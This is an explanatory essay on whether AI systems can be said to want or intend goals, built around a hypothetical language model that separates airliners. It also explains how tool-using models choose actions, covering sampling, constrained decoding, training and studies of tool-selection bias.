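# Whether AI systems want or intend goals, and how tool-using language models choose actions

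## What would it mean for an AI to want or intend something?

People often describe AI systems in mental terms, saying that a chess program wants the centre of the board or that an assistant is trying to fix a bug. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such descriptions are ever literally true. The question has drawn more attention since developers began connecting language models, the programs behind chatbots, to software tools that let a model's output change things outside the conversation. A hypothetical case from air traffic control illustrates the disagreement.

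Two airliners are converging at 35,000 feet, one eastbound and one northbound, both flying at 480 knots. The eastbound flight is 40 nautical miles from the point where their routes cross, and the northbound flight is 42. If neither changes anything, they will pass about 1.4 nautical miles apart in a little over five minutes. For aircraft en route in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets the usual minimum at 5 nautical miles, with 3 allowed in some lower airspace under good radar coverage. Aircraft can be closer than that if they are far enough apart in height, and the same agency's *Chapter 4. IFR* generally requires 1,000 feet between aircraft up to 41,000 feet. So one of them has to turn, climb, descend or change speed.

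A language model, rather than a human controller, directs the aircraft in this piece of sky. The operators have given it a written instruction to keep all aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and have connected it to three tools. One returns the position, height and heading of every flight, another projects the flights' paths some minutes ahead, and the third sends an instruction to a pilot. The model generates a request for the projection, then an instruction for the northbound flight to descend to 34,000 feet. The pilot complies and the aircraft pass safely.

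The next morning, a supervisor reads the log and says that the system wanted to keep the aircraft apart. An engineer disagrees, saying that the operators wanted this and the system did what they had set it up to do.

### Belief, desire, intention and goal

The supervisor's remark follows a pattern that people routinely use to explain each other's actions. Suppose a human controller had sent the same instruction. We would explain that she wanted the flights to stay apart and believed they would come too close unless one of them descended. Her desire identifies the outcome she was aiming for, and her belief links the instruction to that outcome. Together they show why sending it made sense from her point of view.

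Neither the belief nor the desire is enough alone. A controller who has misread the northbound flight's height as 37,000 feet has the same desire but does nothing, because she sees no problem to solve. An examiner who runs the same traffic on a simulator to test the collision alarm has the same belief but also does nothing, because he wants the alarm to sound. Beliefs and desires also help us predict actions. If the first controller had believed that the eastbound flight was already climbing, she would probably have left the northbound one alone.

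A belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way. A desire, or want, is a state that moves a system to bring about what the state represents or aims at. Whether a desire must also be felt is disputed.

Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to be changed to fit desires. In air traffic control, a radar display is roughly like a belief, and a clearance is roughly like a desire. If the display shows a flight at 35,000 feet when it is really at 34,000, someone should correct the display. If the controller has cleared the flight to 34,000 feet and it is still at 35,000, the clearance stays the same and the aircraft has to descend. Similarly, a controller who learns that two flights are too close should stop believing that they are safely apart, but the news gives her no reason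 to stop wanting them apart.

An intention is a commitment to bring something about. It guides planning, and it differs from merely foreseeing a result. The controller may reasonably want to give both flights the direct route and also want to keep them apart, even though these wants conflict. Once she intends to send the northbound flight down, she has settled the matter and plans around it, for instance by checking for other traffic at 34,000 feet. She may foresee that the descent will burn extra fuel without intending it to. Philosophers have several competing theories of what such a commitment is.

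"Goal" is a weaker term than any of these. A goal is an outcome that behaviour is directed towards, whoever set it, and an assigned goal is one stated in the system's instructions. The supervisor and the engineer can agree that separation is the system's assigned goal, but they disagree about whether anything in the system counts as a desire.

### Four things that "it wants X" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "wants", which people use in at least four ways.

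In the least demanding sense, a system wants an outcome if it reliably acts to bring that outcome about. One successful descent is poor evidence of this, since a program that told every northbound flight to descend would have done as well. Better evidence is goal-directed behaviour, which changes with circumstances in ways that keep serving the same outcome. For example, if the northbound pilot refuses to descend because of turbulence below, the system might turn the eastbound flight instead. We often judge what people want from similar patterns of conduct, without looking inside their heads. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, gives the example of a colleague who regularly buys lottery tickets, which leads us to say that he or she wants to win. Shevlin points out that this inference can fail, because the colleague may be keeping a promise to a dead relative.

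Other people hold that a system wants an outcome only if an internal state represents that outcome and drives what the system does. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, Millière and Buckner (2026) set out two conditions on which theories of representation have largely converged. The state must reliably carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information, so that altering the state would alter behaviour in an intelligible way. They add that a state counts as a representation only if it can be wrong.

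Applying these conditions to wanting requires distinguishing desires from beliefs. If researchers found a pattern of activity inside the model that tracked whether two flights were about to come too close, and changing the pattern changed the instructions sent to pilots, they would have found something like a belief. A candidate for a desire would be a different state that marks keeping aircraft apart as the goal. If researchers could reverse that state while leaving the model's information about positions and heights intact, the system should start competently bringing aircraft together.

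A third use of "want" concerns feeling. A thirsty person feels drawn towards water, and some people hold that wanting requires feeling. Shevlin distinguishes "deep" mental terms, which depend on how a state is physically or computationally produced, from "shallow" ones, which depend mainly on what the state does. On this account, nausea is deep, while belief and desire are fairly shallow, so an unfelt desire is conceptually possible. Someone who thinks wanting is like thirst would call it deep.

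Asking the system would not help much. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of reports of wishes and feelings, so they would produce such reports whether or not they had any wishes or feelings. Shevlin also recalls an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine business. Claude wrote that it would deliver goods to customers in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

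Finally, a person may mean that the goal is the system's own rather than a user's. The engineer seems to mean this. In Millière and Buckner's summary, the philosopher Patrick Butlin holds that having a desire requires more than pursuing a goal. The system must also use its goals in practical reasoning, and it must have acquired a coherent, integrated set of them through learning. On his view, most agents built on language models do not meet this standard because designers specify their goals.

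Suppose the operators in the air traffic case instead ask the system to bring two air-show aircraft into close formation. If it pursues that goal as steadily as it pursued separation, its aim of keeping aircraft apart depended on the instruction. Where an aim came from can't be the whole test, however, because the human controller's employer also told her to keep aircraft apart. The aim is presumably hers because she would care about a collision on her day off and would refuse an order to cause one. A language model might show something comparable if its training had left it with a disposition to protect life that persisted across many different instructions. Whether models have such stable dispositions has to be tested empirically and can't be determined from the wording of the assigned goal.

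### Agreeing on the facts and differing on the word

Suppose the supervisor and the engineer agree on all the facts about the system. When a pilot refuses one instruction, the system finds another that works. An internal state represents separation between aircraft as the goal and drives the instructions. The system feels nothing, and its aim came entirely from the operators. The supervisor and the engineer could still disagree about whether the system wants to keep the aircraft apart, and no further experiment would settle the matter, because they mean different things by "want". The supervisor means only that the system steers toward a goal and has an internal state of this kind, while the engineer reserves the word for aims that are felt or that belong to the system itself.

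Shevlin cites the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that whether a computer can think is about as interesting as whether a submarine can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but are reluctant to say that submarines swim, and this choice of words doesn't change the physics of moving through water. Shevlin largely accepts the point but still defends the study of everyday mental words because people care about the answers. Someone who asks whether an AI companion understands them may not be satisfied with a technical report.

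The choice of meaning also matters in practice, because a conclusion that is safe on one meaning may be unsafe on another. If the supervisor infers from "it wants them apart" that the system will cope when a radio fails, she is relying on the steering sense, and she needs evidence of how the system behaves when radios fail. If she infers that it would resist an operator who told it to let the aircraft converge, she is assuming that it has an aim of its own, which the log does not support. The engineer may make the opposite mistake and conclude from "it has no desires of its own" that the system will never take a step its operators did not foresee. This does not follow, because a system can find unexpected routes to a borrowed goal.

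Most disputes mix the two kinds of disagreement. Millière and Buckner observe that researchers study language models with different and often unstated assumptions about what psychological attitudes are, and that these assumptions determine which evidence they count as relevant. Someone who cares only about steering will ask for behavioural tests, while someone who cares about internal states will want to see the model's workings. Whether a system steers and whether it has those internal states are both factual questions, and for any particular system the answer to either may be no.

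### The model and the system around it

So far "the system" has covered several things at once, and it helps to take them apart.

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large web of simple numerical units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. In Millière and Buckner's example, the model might give "be" the highest probability after "To be or not to". To produce longer text, software adds a token to the sequence, runs the model again, and repeats.

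Training sets a model's weights. In the first stage, pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a huge collection of text, often trillions of words. The resulting model is good at continuing a document but unreliable at following instructions. Developers then train it further on examples of requests with suitable responses, and on responses that people have ranked, which pushes its output towards norms such as helpfulness and honesty. This work is normally finished by the time an operator types an instruction about aircraft. The instruction becomes part of the text from which the model computes what comes next, and the weights stay the same.

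AI developers use "agent" to mean a language model together with the tools and other software that let its output have effects. The model produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a flight number and a height. Other software executes the call and adds the result to the text the model receives next. This repeating cycle is called the agent loop. Philosophers often use the word "agent" more strictly. Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to select outputs for their value in reaching a goal over several steps. Calling a product an agent therefore doesn't establish that it is one in the philosophers' sense, much less that it wants anything.

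A claim about wanting may be true of the whole system and false of the model, or the reverse. Suppose the operators add a simple program that blocks any instruction that would bring two aircraft within 5 miles of each other and makes the model try again. The whole system may then keep aircraft apart very reliably even if the model is careless, largely because of the added program. The system's memory also depends on more than the model. The accumulated text records that the northbound flight has already received its instruction, and if the operators delete that text, the same model may issue the instruction again. In a related point about belief, Shevlin notes that much of what a language model picks up in conversation lasts only as long as that conversation.

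The assigned goal is also in the text. The same model, with identical weights, could be helping someone else plan a wedding at that moment, and it would be odd to say that the model wants to keep aircraft apart while it does so. The supervisor's claim is more plausible if it is about this running system, with this instruction and these tools. But a disposition that training has left in the weights would also be present during the wedding planning, so it makes sense to attribute that disposition to the model.

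### Air traffic software in 2026

Real air traffic control in the United States does use AI, though in a different role. On 21 September 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began limited use of Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), a platform built by Air Space Intelligence, in the airspace around Washington, D.C. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART covered all 22 of the country's en-route control centres by 12 November, despite earlier concerns in Congress about testing and oversight.

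One of the software's functions is similar to the example. When the FAA chose the company in June, The Star's *FAA taps Air Space Intelligence for AI traffic control tool* (2026) reported that the software could predict when two flights might converge and suggest route changes.

FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* describes SMART as predictive AI that uses 200 streams of data, including weather and staffing, to anticipate demand and reduce delays. SMART controls no aircraft, so it is not an example of a language model doing so. Its main users are traffic managers, who manage the flow of flights across the whole airspace, while controllers remain responsible for keeping individual aircraft apart. The FAA, quoted in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, says that its staff review every recommendation and that local managers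 can accept or decline the scheduling suggestions.

Phillip Buckendorf, the company's chief executive, put it more strongly in an interview, KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*: "The machine never makes a decision." His claim is about authority, since a person, who can have wants and intentions in every sense of the words, decides whether to act on the recommendation. Whether the software steers towards anything is a separate question. Buckendorf also says that it looks for the optimal path for every flight in the country. A program that adjusts its recommendations to the weather to keep delays down could meet the least demanding sense of wanting, even if a person makes the final decision on every flight.

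In the constructed case, a person no longer reviews the recommendation. The model's tool call goes to other software, which sends the instruction straight to the pilot.

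## How does a tool-using language model choose its next action?

The instruction for the northbound flight to descend to 34,000 feet was a tool call, a few dozen tokens that the model added to a long passage of text. Every step in the agent loop affects the resulting action, but much of the loop runs outside the model.

### What the model receives

The model's context is the text it continues. In the air traffic system, it contains the operators' instruction to keep aircraft apart, a description of each of the three tools, and a record of events so far. *Define tools*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, describes how the company's servers combine the tool descriptions, the tool settings and the operator's instructions into one opening block. According to OpenAI's *function calling*, the company puts tool descriptions into a format the model was trained on and adds them to the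 system message, which carries standing instructions.

A tool description has a name, an explanation in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments that the tool takes. The third tool in the air traffic case might have the following description, written in JSON, a common notation for structured data:

```json
{
  "name": "send_instruction",
  "description": "Sends one instruction to the pilot of one flight. Use it when the projection shows two flights coming within 5 nautical miles of each other with less than 1,000 feet between them. Returns the pilot's reply, not the flight's new position.",
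  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "flight": {"type": "string"},
      "change": {"type": "string", "enum": ["altitude", "heading", "speed"]},
      "value": {"type": "integer", "description": "Feet, degrees or knots"}
    },
    "required": ["flight", "change", "value"]
  }
}
```

The model receives this description but not the program behind it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that Claude gets only the schema and, later, the result. The context above does not show whether `send_instruction` reaches a real pilot or a simulator.

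Developers put a lot of effort into these descriptions. Anthropic asks for at least three or four sentences per tool and considers detailed descriptions the biggest influence on how well a model uses tools. OpenAI suggests asking whether an intern could use the tool correctly with only the information the model has. The second sentence of the description above also repeats part of the assigned goal. If the operators deleted their main instruction but kept the description, the model would still have instructions for when to separate aircraft.

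### Reasoning before the call

Many current models write out some reasoning before they produce a tool call. A model managing air traffic, for example, might write that two flights will pass 1.4 miles apart, that there is no traffic at 34,000 feet, and that the northbound flight should therefore descend. This reasoning consists of ordinary tokens, which join the context and affect every later token. Once the model has written this conclusion, it is much more likely to produce a call for a descent.

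The reasoning can also carry over to later steps. OpenAI requires developers who use its reasoning models to send the reasoning back with each tool result. If the reasoning includes a plan to lower the northbound flight now and return it to its old altitude in ten minutes, the second part is still in the context when the pilot replies.

### From scores to a tool call

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, known as a logit. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

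$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of option $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how strongly the probabilities favor higher-scoring options. Software then usually draws one option at random according to these probabilities.

Suppose the projection has just shown the conflict and, for simplicity, that the model scores whole actions. It scores checking for conflicts again at 2.0, changing an altitude at 3.5, changing a heading at 2.5, and replying without calling a tool at 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 33.12, 12.18 and 1, which add up to 53.69. The altitude change therefore has a probability of 33.12 divided by 53.69, or about 62%. At a temperature of 0.5, every score doubles before the software takes exponentials, and the probability of the altitude change rises to about 84%.

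| Next step | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1, altitude changes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for conflicts | 2.0 | 14% | 4% | 36% |
| Change altitude | 3.5 | 62% | 84% | 0% |
| Change heading | 2.5 | 23% | 11% | 59% |
| Plain reply | 0 | 2% | 0.1% | 5% |

These numbers are illustrative, and rounding makes some columns add up to slightly more or less than 100%.

The same model with the same context can take different actions on different runs. Some of this variation has little bearing on whether the system is steering towards keeping the flights apart, since a turn may do that as well as a descent. The plain reply is more worrying because it sends nothing to either pilot. If the system faced 50 such decisions at a temperature of 1, it would have about a 61% chance of giving at least one plain reply, compared with about 4% at a temperature of 0.5. An operator can therefore make the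 system look much more single-minded by lowering the temperature, without changing the model or its instructions.

Real models score tokens, not whole tools. The call that the model produces might look like this:

```json
{"name": "send_instruction",
 "input": {"flight": "NORTH42", "change": "altitude", "value": 34000}}
```

The model writes the call one token at a time, computing new scores for the possible next tokens at each step. By the time it reaches the value of `"change"`, it has already written that the call sends an instruction and that the instruction is for the northbound flight. The options for that value are "altitude", "heading" and "speed", and once the model has written "altitude", a height in feet becomes much more probable than a compass bearing. The probability of the whole call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a call had 30 tokens and each had a probability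 of 0.99, the model would produce that exact call about 74% of the time.

Researchers often summarize this process in one expression. *AutoTool* (Jia and Li, 2026) describes the choice of an action as a draw from $p(a \mid o, G, \mathcal{T})$, the probability of action $a$ given the latest observation $o$, the task goal $G$ and the available tools $\mathcal{T}$. The goal is one of three inputs, and the formula does not specify whether the network processes it differently from the other two. Researchers investigate that question by examining the model's activations.

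### What else narrows the choice

Without constraints, a model might write "thirty-four thousand" where the software needs digits. Developers can prevent this with constrained decoding, which *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes. Before each token, a separate program checks which tokens in the vocabulary would keep the output within a set of rules. It sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero, and the software samples from the rest. In an example from *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025), only a quotation mark or a closing brace can follow the opening brace of a JSON object, so the program blocks everything else.

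The last column of the table shows how blocking one option changes the probabilities of the others. If the operators remove "altitude" from the schema and the other scores stay the same, the probability of the heading change rises from 23% to 59%, even though the model scores it no higher than before.

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a constrained decoding setting that guarantees the tool's name will be valid and its arguments will match the schema. For example, a booking tool that needs the number of passengers will receive 2 instead of "two". But the guarantee covers only the form of the call. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a database query can be grammatically correct and still request the wrong data. In the air traffic case, an instruction to descend to 340 feet would pass the schema above because 340 is an integer.

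Format rules can also stop a model from acting at all. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examines systems in which the developer requires the model's output to follow a fixed JSON format while its tool calls use a different notation. The rules then block the tokens that open a tool call. If this happened in the air traffic system, the log would show that the model received a conflict warning and wrote a report about it. The software would have made the tool call impossible, but the supervisor might reasonably conclude from the log that the model had no inclination to separate the aircraft.

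Developers can use settings to require or forbid tool calls. OpenAI's default lets the model call any number of tools or none. Other settings require at least one call, require a particular tool, limit the model to a subset of tools, or forbid calls. Anthropic has similar settings. When a developer forces a call, Anthropic's software writes the beginning of the model's response, so the model produces no reasoning first. Several of Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, reject requests to force a call, so developers have to rely on the prompt. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* reports that adding a line such as "Use the tools to investigate before responding" makes calls more frequent.

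Large systems also limit which tools the model receives. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* estimates that a typical set of tool descriptions for five workplace services takes up about 55,000 tokens, and reports that Claude becomes worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. Developers can instead register up to 10,000 tools whose descriptions stay out of the context. To find a tool, the model writes a search query and by default receives up to five matching descriptions. OpenAI also offers tool search and suggests starting each turn with fewer than 20 tools. The model will almost never choose a tool that the search misses, however useful it would have been. The air traffic system would not need tool search because it has only three tools.

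Some designs skip the model for routine steps. Jia and Li recorded 6,014 tool calls by an agent working through simulated science experiments and found strong patterns in their order. For example, the agent looked around after 88.7% of its moves to a new place. Their program, AutoTool, keeps a graph of which calls have followed which. When the graph and the current situation point clearly enough to one tool, and the program can fill in all the arguments, it makes the call without running the language model. This cut the cost of running the model by up to 30%, with similar progress on the tasks. If the air traffic operators installed a similar program, the model might choose to send an instruction, and the program might then select the follow-up check from its record of past calls.

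### Execution and the return trip

According to Anthropic's documentation, "The model never runs anything on its own." The operators' program reads the tool's name and arguments, applies any checks the operators have built in, and sends the instruction. It then adds the result to the context and runs the model again. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that each call has an identifier so that the program can match results to requests. If a call fails, the program can return an error message, and the model's next output may be a corrected call.

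In the air traffic case, the whole loop might run as follows:

1. The model receives its instructions, the tool descriptions and a note that two flights are converging. It calls the projection tool.
2. The software runs the projection and adds the result, which is that the flights will pass 1.4 nautical miles apart.
3. The model calls `send_instruction` with a descent to 34,000 feet for the northbound flight.
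4. The software transmits the instruction and adds the pilot's acknowledgement.
5. The model calls the projection tool again, and the software adds a result showing no conflict.
6. The model writes a short summary without a tool call, and the loop ends.

The accumulated text is the system's memory between these steps, so Anthropic has the developer's program send the original messages, the model's earlier response and the new results each time.

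The loop can also end for reasons unrelated to the aircraft. In Anthropic's system, it continues as long as the model's response ends in a tool call. It stops when the model gives a final answer, reaches the response's length limit, or refuses to continue. Tools that run on Anthropic's servers have a separate cap on the number of rounds. A human controller who has separated two flights keeps watching the screen, but once the loop ends, the model does nothing until a program starts it again. The operators might set that program to run every ten seconds or whenever the radar shows a new aircraft.

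### How models learn to call tools

Two 2023 papers are the usual starting points. ReAct had a language model alternate between writing a thought, taking an action and reading the result, and many later agent programs copied this cycle. Toolformer trained a language model further so that it learned to call tools.

Developers now train models for tool use in two main ways, and a recent air traffic study used both. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) trained a model with about 7 billion weights to keep delivery drones apart over a simulated Frisco, Texas. The model read a description of a drone's surroundings and chose whether the drone should speed up, hold its speed or slow down. Choosing among these three options is simpler than writing a full tool call, but the same training methods apply.

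The first method is imitation. Sharifi and colleagues wrote a set of if-then rules meant to reflect how a careful controller or pilot would act, ran the rules in simulated traffic, and collected more than 38,000 situations paired with the action the rules prescribed. Training then adjusted the model to make those actions more probable, by reducing the quantity

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

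averaged over the examples, where $x$ is the situation, $y$ the prescribed action and $\theta$ the model's adjustable weights. If the model gives the prescribed action a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39, and at 0.9 it falls to about 0.11. Nothing in this formula refers to separation. If the rules prescribed a bad action, training would push the model towards it just as firmly.

The other method is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and a scoring program rewards the better ones. Sharifi and colleagues had the model produce several responses to the same situation and scored each one. They then compared each reward with the average for the group:

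$$\hat{A}^{(k)} = R(x, y^{(k)}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R(x, y^{(j)})$$

If four responses earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.5. Training makes the best response more probable and the worst less probable, and leaves the probabilities of the middle two roughly unchanged. Another term limits how much a single update can change the model. The reward in this study covered separation, right of way and a preference for cautious manoeuvres, so the resulting tendencies might reflect any mixture of these.

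Training the model by imitation clearly improved its decisions and greatly reduced near mid-air collisions in simulation. Reinforcement learning improved coordination somewhat further, but the model trained this way performed less well when other drones followed different policies.

Developers can also base the reward on the outcome of a whole task, such as whether all aircraft stayed apart for a simulated hour. Training then favours any sequence of calls that works, including ones that no human demonstrated. This is one reason to expect flexible behaviour from such models. But the reward is a number that the training program uses to change the weights. The air traffic model receives no reward when the two airliners pass safely, and its context need not mention rewards at all.

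Commercial practice in 2025 and 2026 combines this training with the controls described above. Anthropic publishes fixed descriptions for some common tools, such as one for editing text files, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used those exact descriptions. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably, and recovers from errors better, than it does with equivalent custom tools. If Claude's behaviour depended only on the outcome it was working towards, it should use both equally well, so some of its competence comes from familiarity with particular tools. A supervisor should take this into account before treating reliable action as a measure of how much a system wants something.

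### An early test in simulated air traffic

Something close to the air traffic example already exists in a simulator. In *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (2024), Andriuškevičius and Sun of Delft University of Technology connected language models to BlueSky, the open-source air traffic simulator that Sharifi and colleagues later used, and asked the models to resolve conflicts without human help.

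The models had five tools. One listed every aircraft's position, height, heading and speed, another returned details of each pair in conflict, and a third watched the traffic for a chosen number of seconds. A fourth sent commands such as `ALT FLIGHT2 18000`, which told an aircraft to fly at 18,000 feet. The last searched an "experience library", a database of notes on which commands had helped in earlier conflicts and which had not. The prompt contained the goal, the separation requirements and a growing log of tool calls and results.

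In one run, the model showed a small piece of goal-directed behaviour. It turned one of two converging aircraft to a new heading and then monitored the traffic for ten seconds. The conflict remained, so it sent the other aircraft down to 18,000 feet, and the next check found no conflict.

Andriuškevičius and Sun first tried five models on 12 scenarios at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, and found that 0.3 gave the most stable results. They then tested the two best models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, on 120 scenarios with two, three or four aircraft. In every scenario, the aircraft would have collided if nobody had acted. Some tests used a single model in a loop. Others split the work between three copies: a planner that wrote a plan in ordinary language, an executor that turned it into commands, and a verifier that checked the result and made a new plan if necessary.

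| Model | Set-up | Resolved | Too close | Collision or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Single | 112 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Single, with library | 119 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Three roles | 116 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Three roles, with library | 116 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3 | Single | 62 | 45 | 13 |
| Llama 3 | Single, with library | 91 | 23 | 6 |
| Llama 3 | Three roles | 115 | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3 | Three roles, with library | 115 | 3 | 2 |

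Some failures came from bad reasoning. Llama's planner once proposed a vertical gap of 500 feet and wrote that this was more than the required 2,000. Others came from how the planner, executor and verifier worked together. GPT-4o's planner told two aircraft to maintain their heights, but the executor sent commands only to the other two. The verifier sometimes intervened before an aircraft had finished climbing or descending, and once directed two aircraft to climb towards each other.

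Andriuškevičius and Sun revised the prompts and reran the failed scenarios. The single GPT-4o agent, which had failed eight, now failed none. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had designed the changes around those failures. They did not rerun the scenarios that had gone well, where the new prompts could have introduced errors. Some of the improvement could also be luck, because a sampled model can answer differently on a second attempt.

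The study has other limits. It used a simulator, so it did not test what happens when pilots mishear commands, and no human controllers attempted the same scenarios for comparison. On the university's own computers, Llama would have needed more than ten minutes for a complex four-aircraft conflict, about twice the time available to the two airliners in the constructed example, although a commercial service ran the model far faster. Both models are also old by 2026 standards, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. More recently, *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) measured how closely models reproduce what human controllers say in operational dialogue.

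### Where a goal could reside

The operators wrote the goal of separation into the instructions, and a different instruction, as in the air-show case, would probably lead to different calls. But the instructions affect the calls only because training has produced a model that tends to follow instructions, so some of what turns the goal into action must be in the weights.

The weights might also contain a tendency to keep aircraft apart whatever the instructions say. This is hard to determine from the drone study because Sharifi and colleagues trained their model on thousands of examples of keeping drones apart and also stated the aim of safe separation in the prompt. They used the same prompt format in training and in use. When the model slows a drone down, it could be following the prompt, the trained habit or both. Removing the aim from the prompt, or reversing it, would help separate the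 two explanations.

Written reasoning may also determine the next action, particularly in plans that take several steps. In the three-role Delft system, the executor worked from the planner's text and skipped one instruction because the planner had left out the numbers. The executor needed no aim of its own beyond turning sentences into commands. A plan in the context can therefore guide a series of actions even if the part of the system that issues the commands doesn't need the reason for them.

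Finally, the goal might belong to the loop as a whole. With the same weights, Llama resolved 62 of the 120 conflicts when it worked alone and 115 when three copies divided the work. In the least demanding sense of "want", the supervisor has more reason to say that the three-copy system wanted to keep the aircraft apart than that Llama did. The loop could be this reliable even if no state inside the model represents the goal.

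## Does tool choice follow the task or the wording?

The air traffic model used `send_instruction` to tell the northbound flight to descend after a projection showed a conflict. The tool's description included an instruction to use it when a projection shows a conflict. The model may have picked the tool because it would keep the aircraft apart or because the wording of the description matched the projection, and the log is consistent with both explanations.

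The operators could test whether tool choice follows the task or the wording by changing one thing at a time. If a choice serves a goal, it should change when the task changes and stay the same when only irrelevant features change. If the projection now shows the flights passing 12 nautical miles apart, the model should send neither pilot an instruction. If the operators bring the conflict back but list the tools in a different order, the model should send an instruction as before, since the order of the list doesn't affect the aircraft.

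Changing a tool's description is a less clear-cut test than changing the order, because the description is the model's main evidence about what the tool does. If the operators rewrote the description to say that `send_instruction` orders catering, a model that wanted to keep the aircraft apart would have good reason to stop using the tool.

### Choosing between equivalent tools

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025, *BIASBUSTERS*) had language models choose between tools that did the same job, so the task gave no reason to prefer any of them.

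The tools came from a large catalogue of commercial web services. Software grouped services with similar descriptions, GPT-4 flagged any that could not do the group's task, and the researchers refined the groups by hand. This produced ten groups of five services, for tasks such as weather forecasting and translation. For each group, GPT-4 then wrote 100 requests that all five services could handle, and the researchers removed any that favoured one provider.

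Seven models responded to these requests. Each time, the model received the request and the five service descriptions, wrote brief reasoning and made at most one call. Every request appeared five times, with the list rotated so that each service was at the top once.

Blankenstein and colleagues then compared each model's choices with an even split:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

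Here $K$ is the number of services and $P_i$ is the share of choices that went to service $i$. A model that picks each of five services 20% of the time scores 0. If it picks one service 60% of the time and each of the others 10%, it scores 0.4, because 40% of its choices would have to move to make the split even. Applying the same formula to positions in the list measures a preference for tools near the top. The combined score is the average of the two scores.

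| Model | Bias by service | Bias by position | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

The combined scores understate how strongly a model can favour one service. Because the list rotates, a model that always chose the same service would choose every position equally often. It would score 0.8 for service and 0 for position, which gives a combined score of only 0.4, not far above the scores of GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek. Position mattered most in groups where no single service stood out. Most of the models also favoured the same services, which suggests that their preferences have a common cause.

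Descriptions influenced the models' choices more than any other factor the researchers identified. The models tended to choose a service more often if its description resembled the requests, although the correlation was modest, at 0.41 for Qwen and 0.33 for Gemini. For GPT-4.1 mini it was only 0.11, which could be chance. Promotional words and the number of arguments made little consistent difference. Together, the seven features the researchers measured explained less than 40% of the variation in any model's choices.

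Altering the descriptions had larger effects. When Blankenstein and colleagues replaced the most popular service's description with random text, about 42% of Gemini's choices changed. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services changed about 34%. The results varied a lot between groups. The swap reversed the ranking in one group and changed almost nothing in another. Scrambling the names, descriptions and arguments together made the choices even more uneven, although the remaining text contained almost no reason to prefer any service.

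Training can also create a preference. Further training on about 3.5 million tokens of text that kept mentioning one language-detection service raised that service's share of a small Qwen model's choices from 0.6% to 12.8%. Most of the rise came in the first third of the training. This small trained disposition has nothing to do with how well the service detects languages.

The proposed remedy is to have a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, list the tools that can handle the request, and then have ordinary software pick one at random. This cut the combined score from 0.380 to 0.094. In a separate test with eight candidate tools per request, 99.6% of the tools the smaller model listed were suitable, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones.

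A model that favors some of several equally good tools may still have a goal, since any of them would serve it. Someone who always takes the carton of milk nearest the door still wants milk. But uneven choices do show that something other than the goal partly determines which tool the model picks. The remedy also provides some evidence that models respond to the task, since a fairly small model almost always kept to tools that could do the job.

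Wording becomes a problem when it outweighs a difference between tools that matters for the task. The air traffic model might, for example, keep using the first projection tool on its list after several results arrive too late to be useful. Blankenstein and colleagues allowed only one call per request, so their models had no earlier results to learn from. The models are also old by 2026 standards, and larger Qwen models were less biased than smaller ones.

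### Habit or a sensible routine

The order of an agent's actions can be as lopsided as its choice of tools. Jia and Li reported that in 322 runs of a simulation called ScienceWorld, the agent followed `go_to` with `look_around` 88.7% of the time. Other sequences were less regular. After `focus_on` and then `wait`, for instance, the agent looked around 55.7% of the time.

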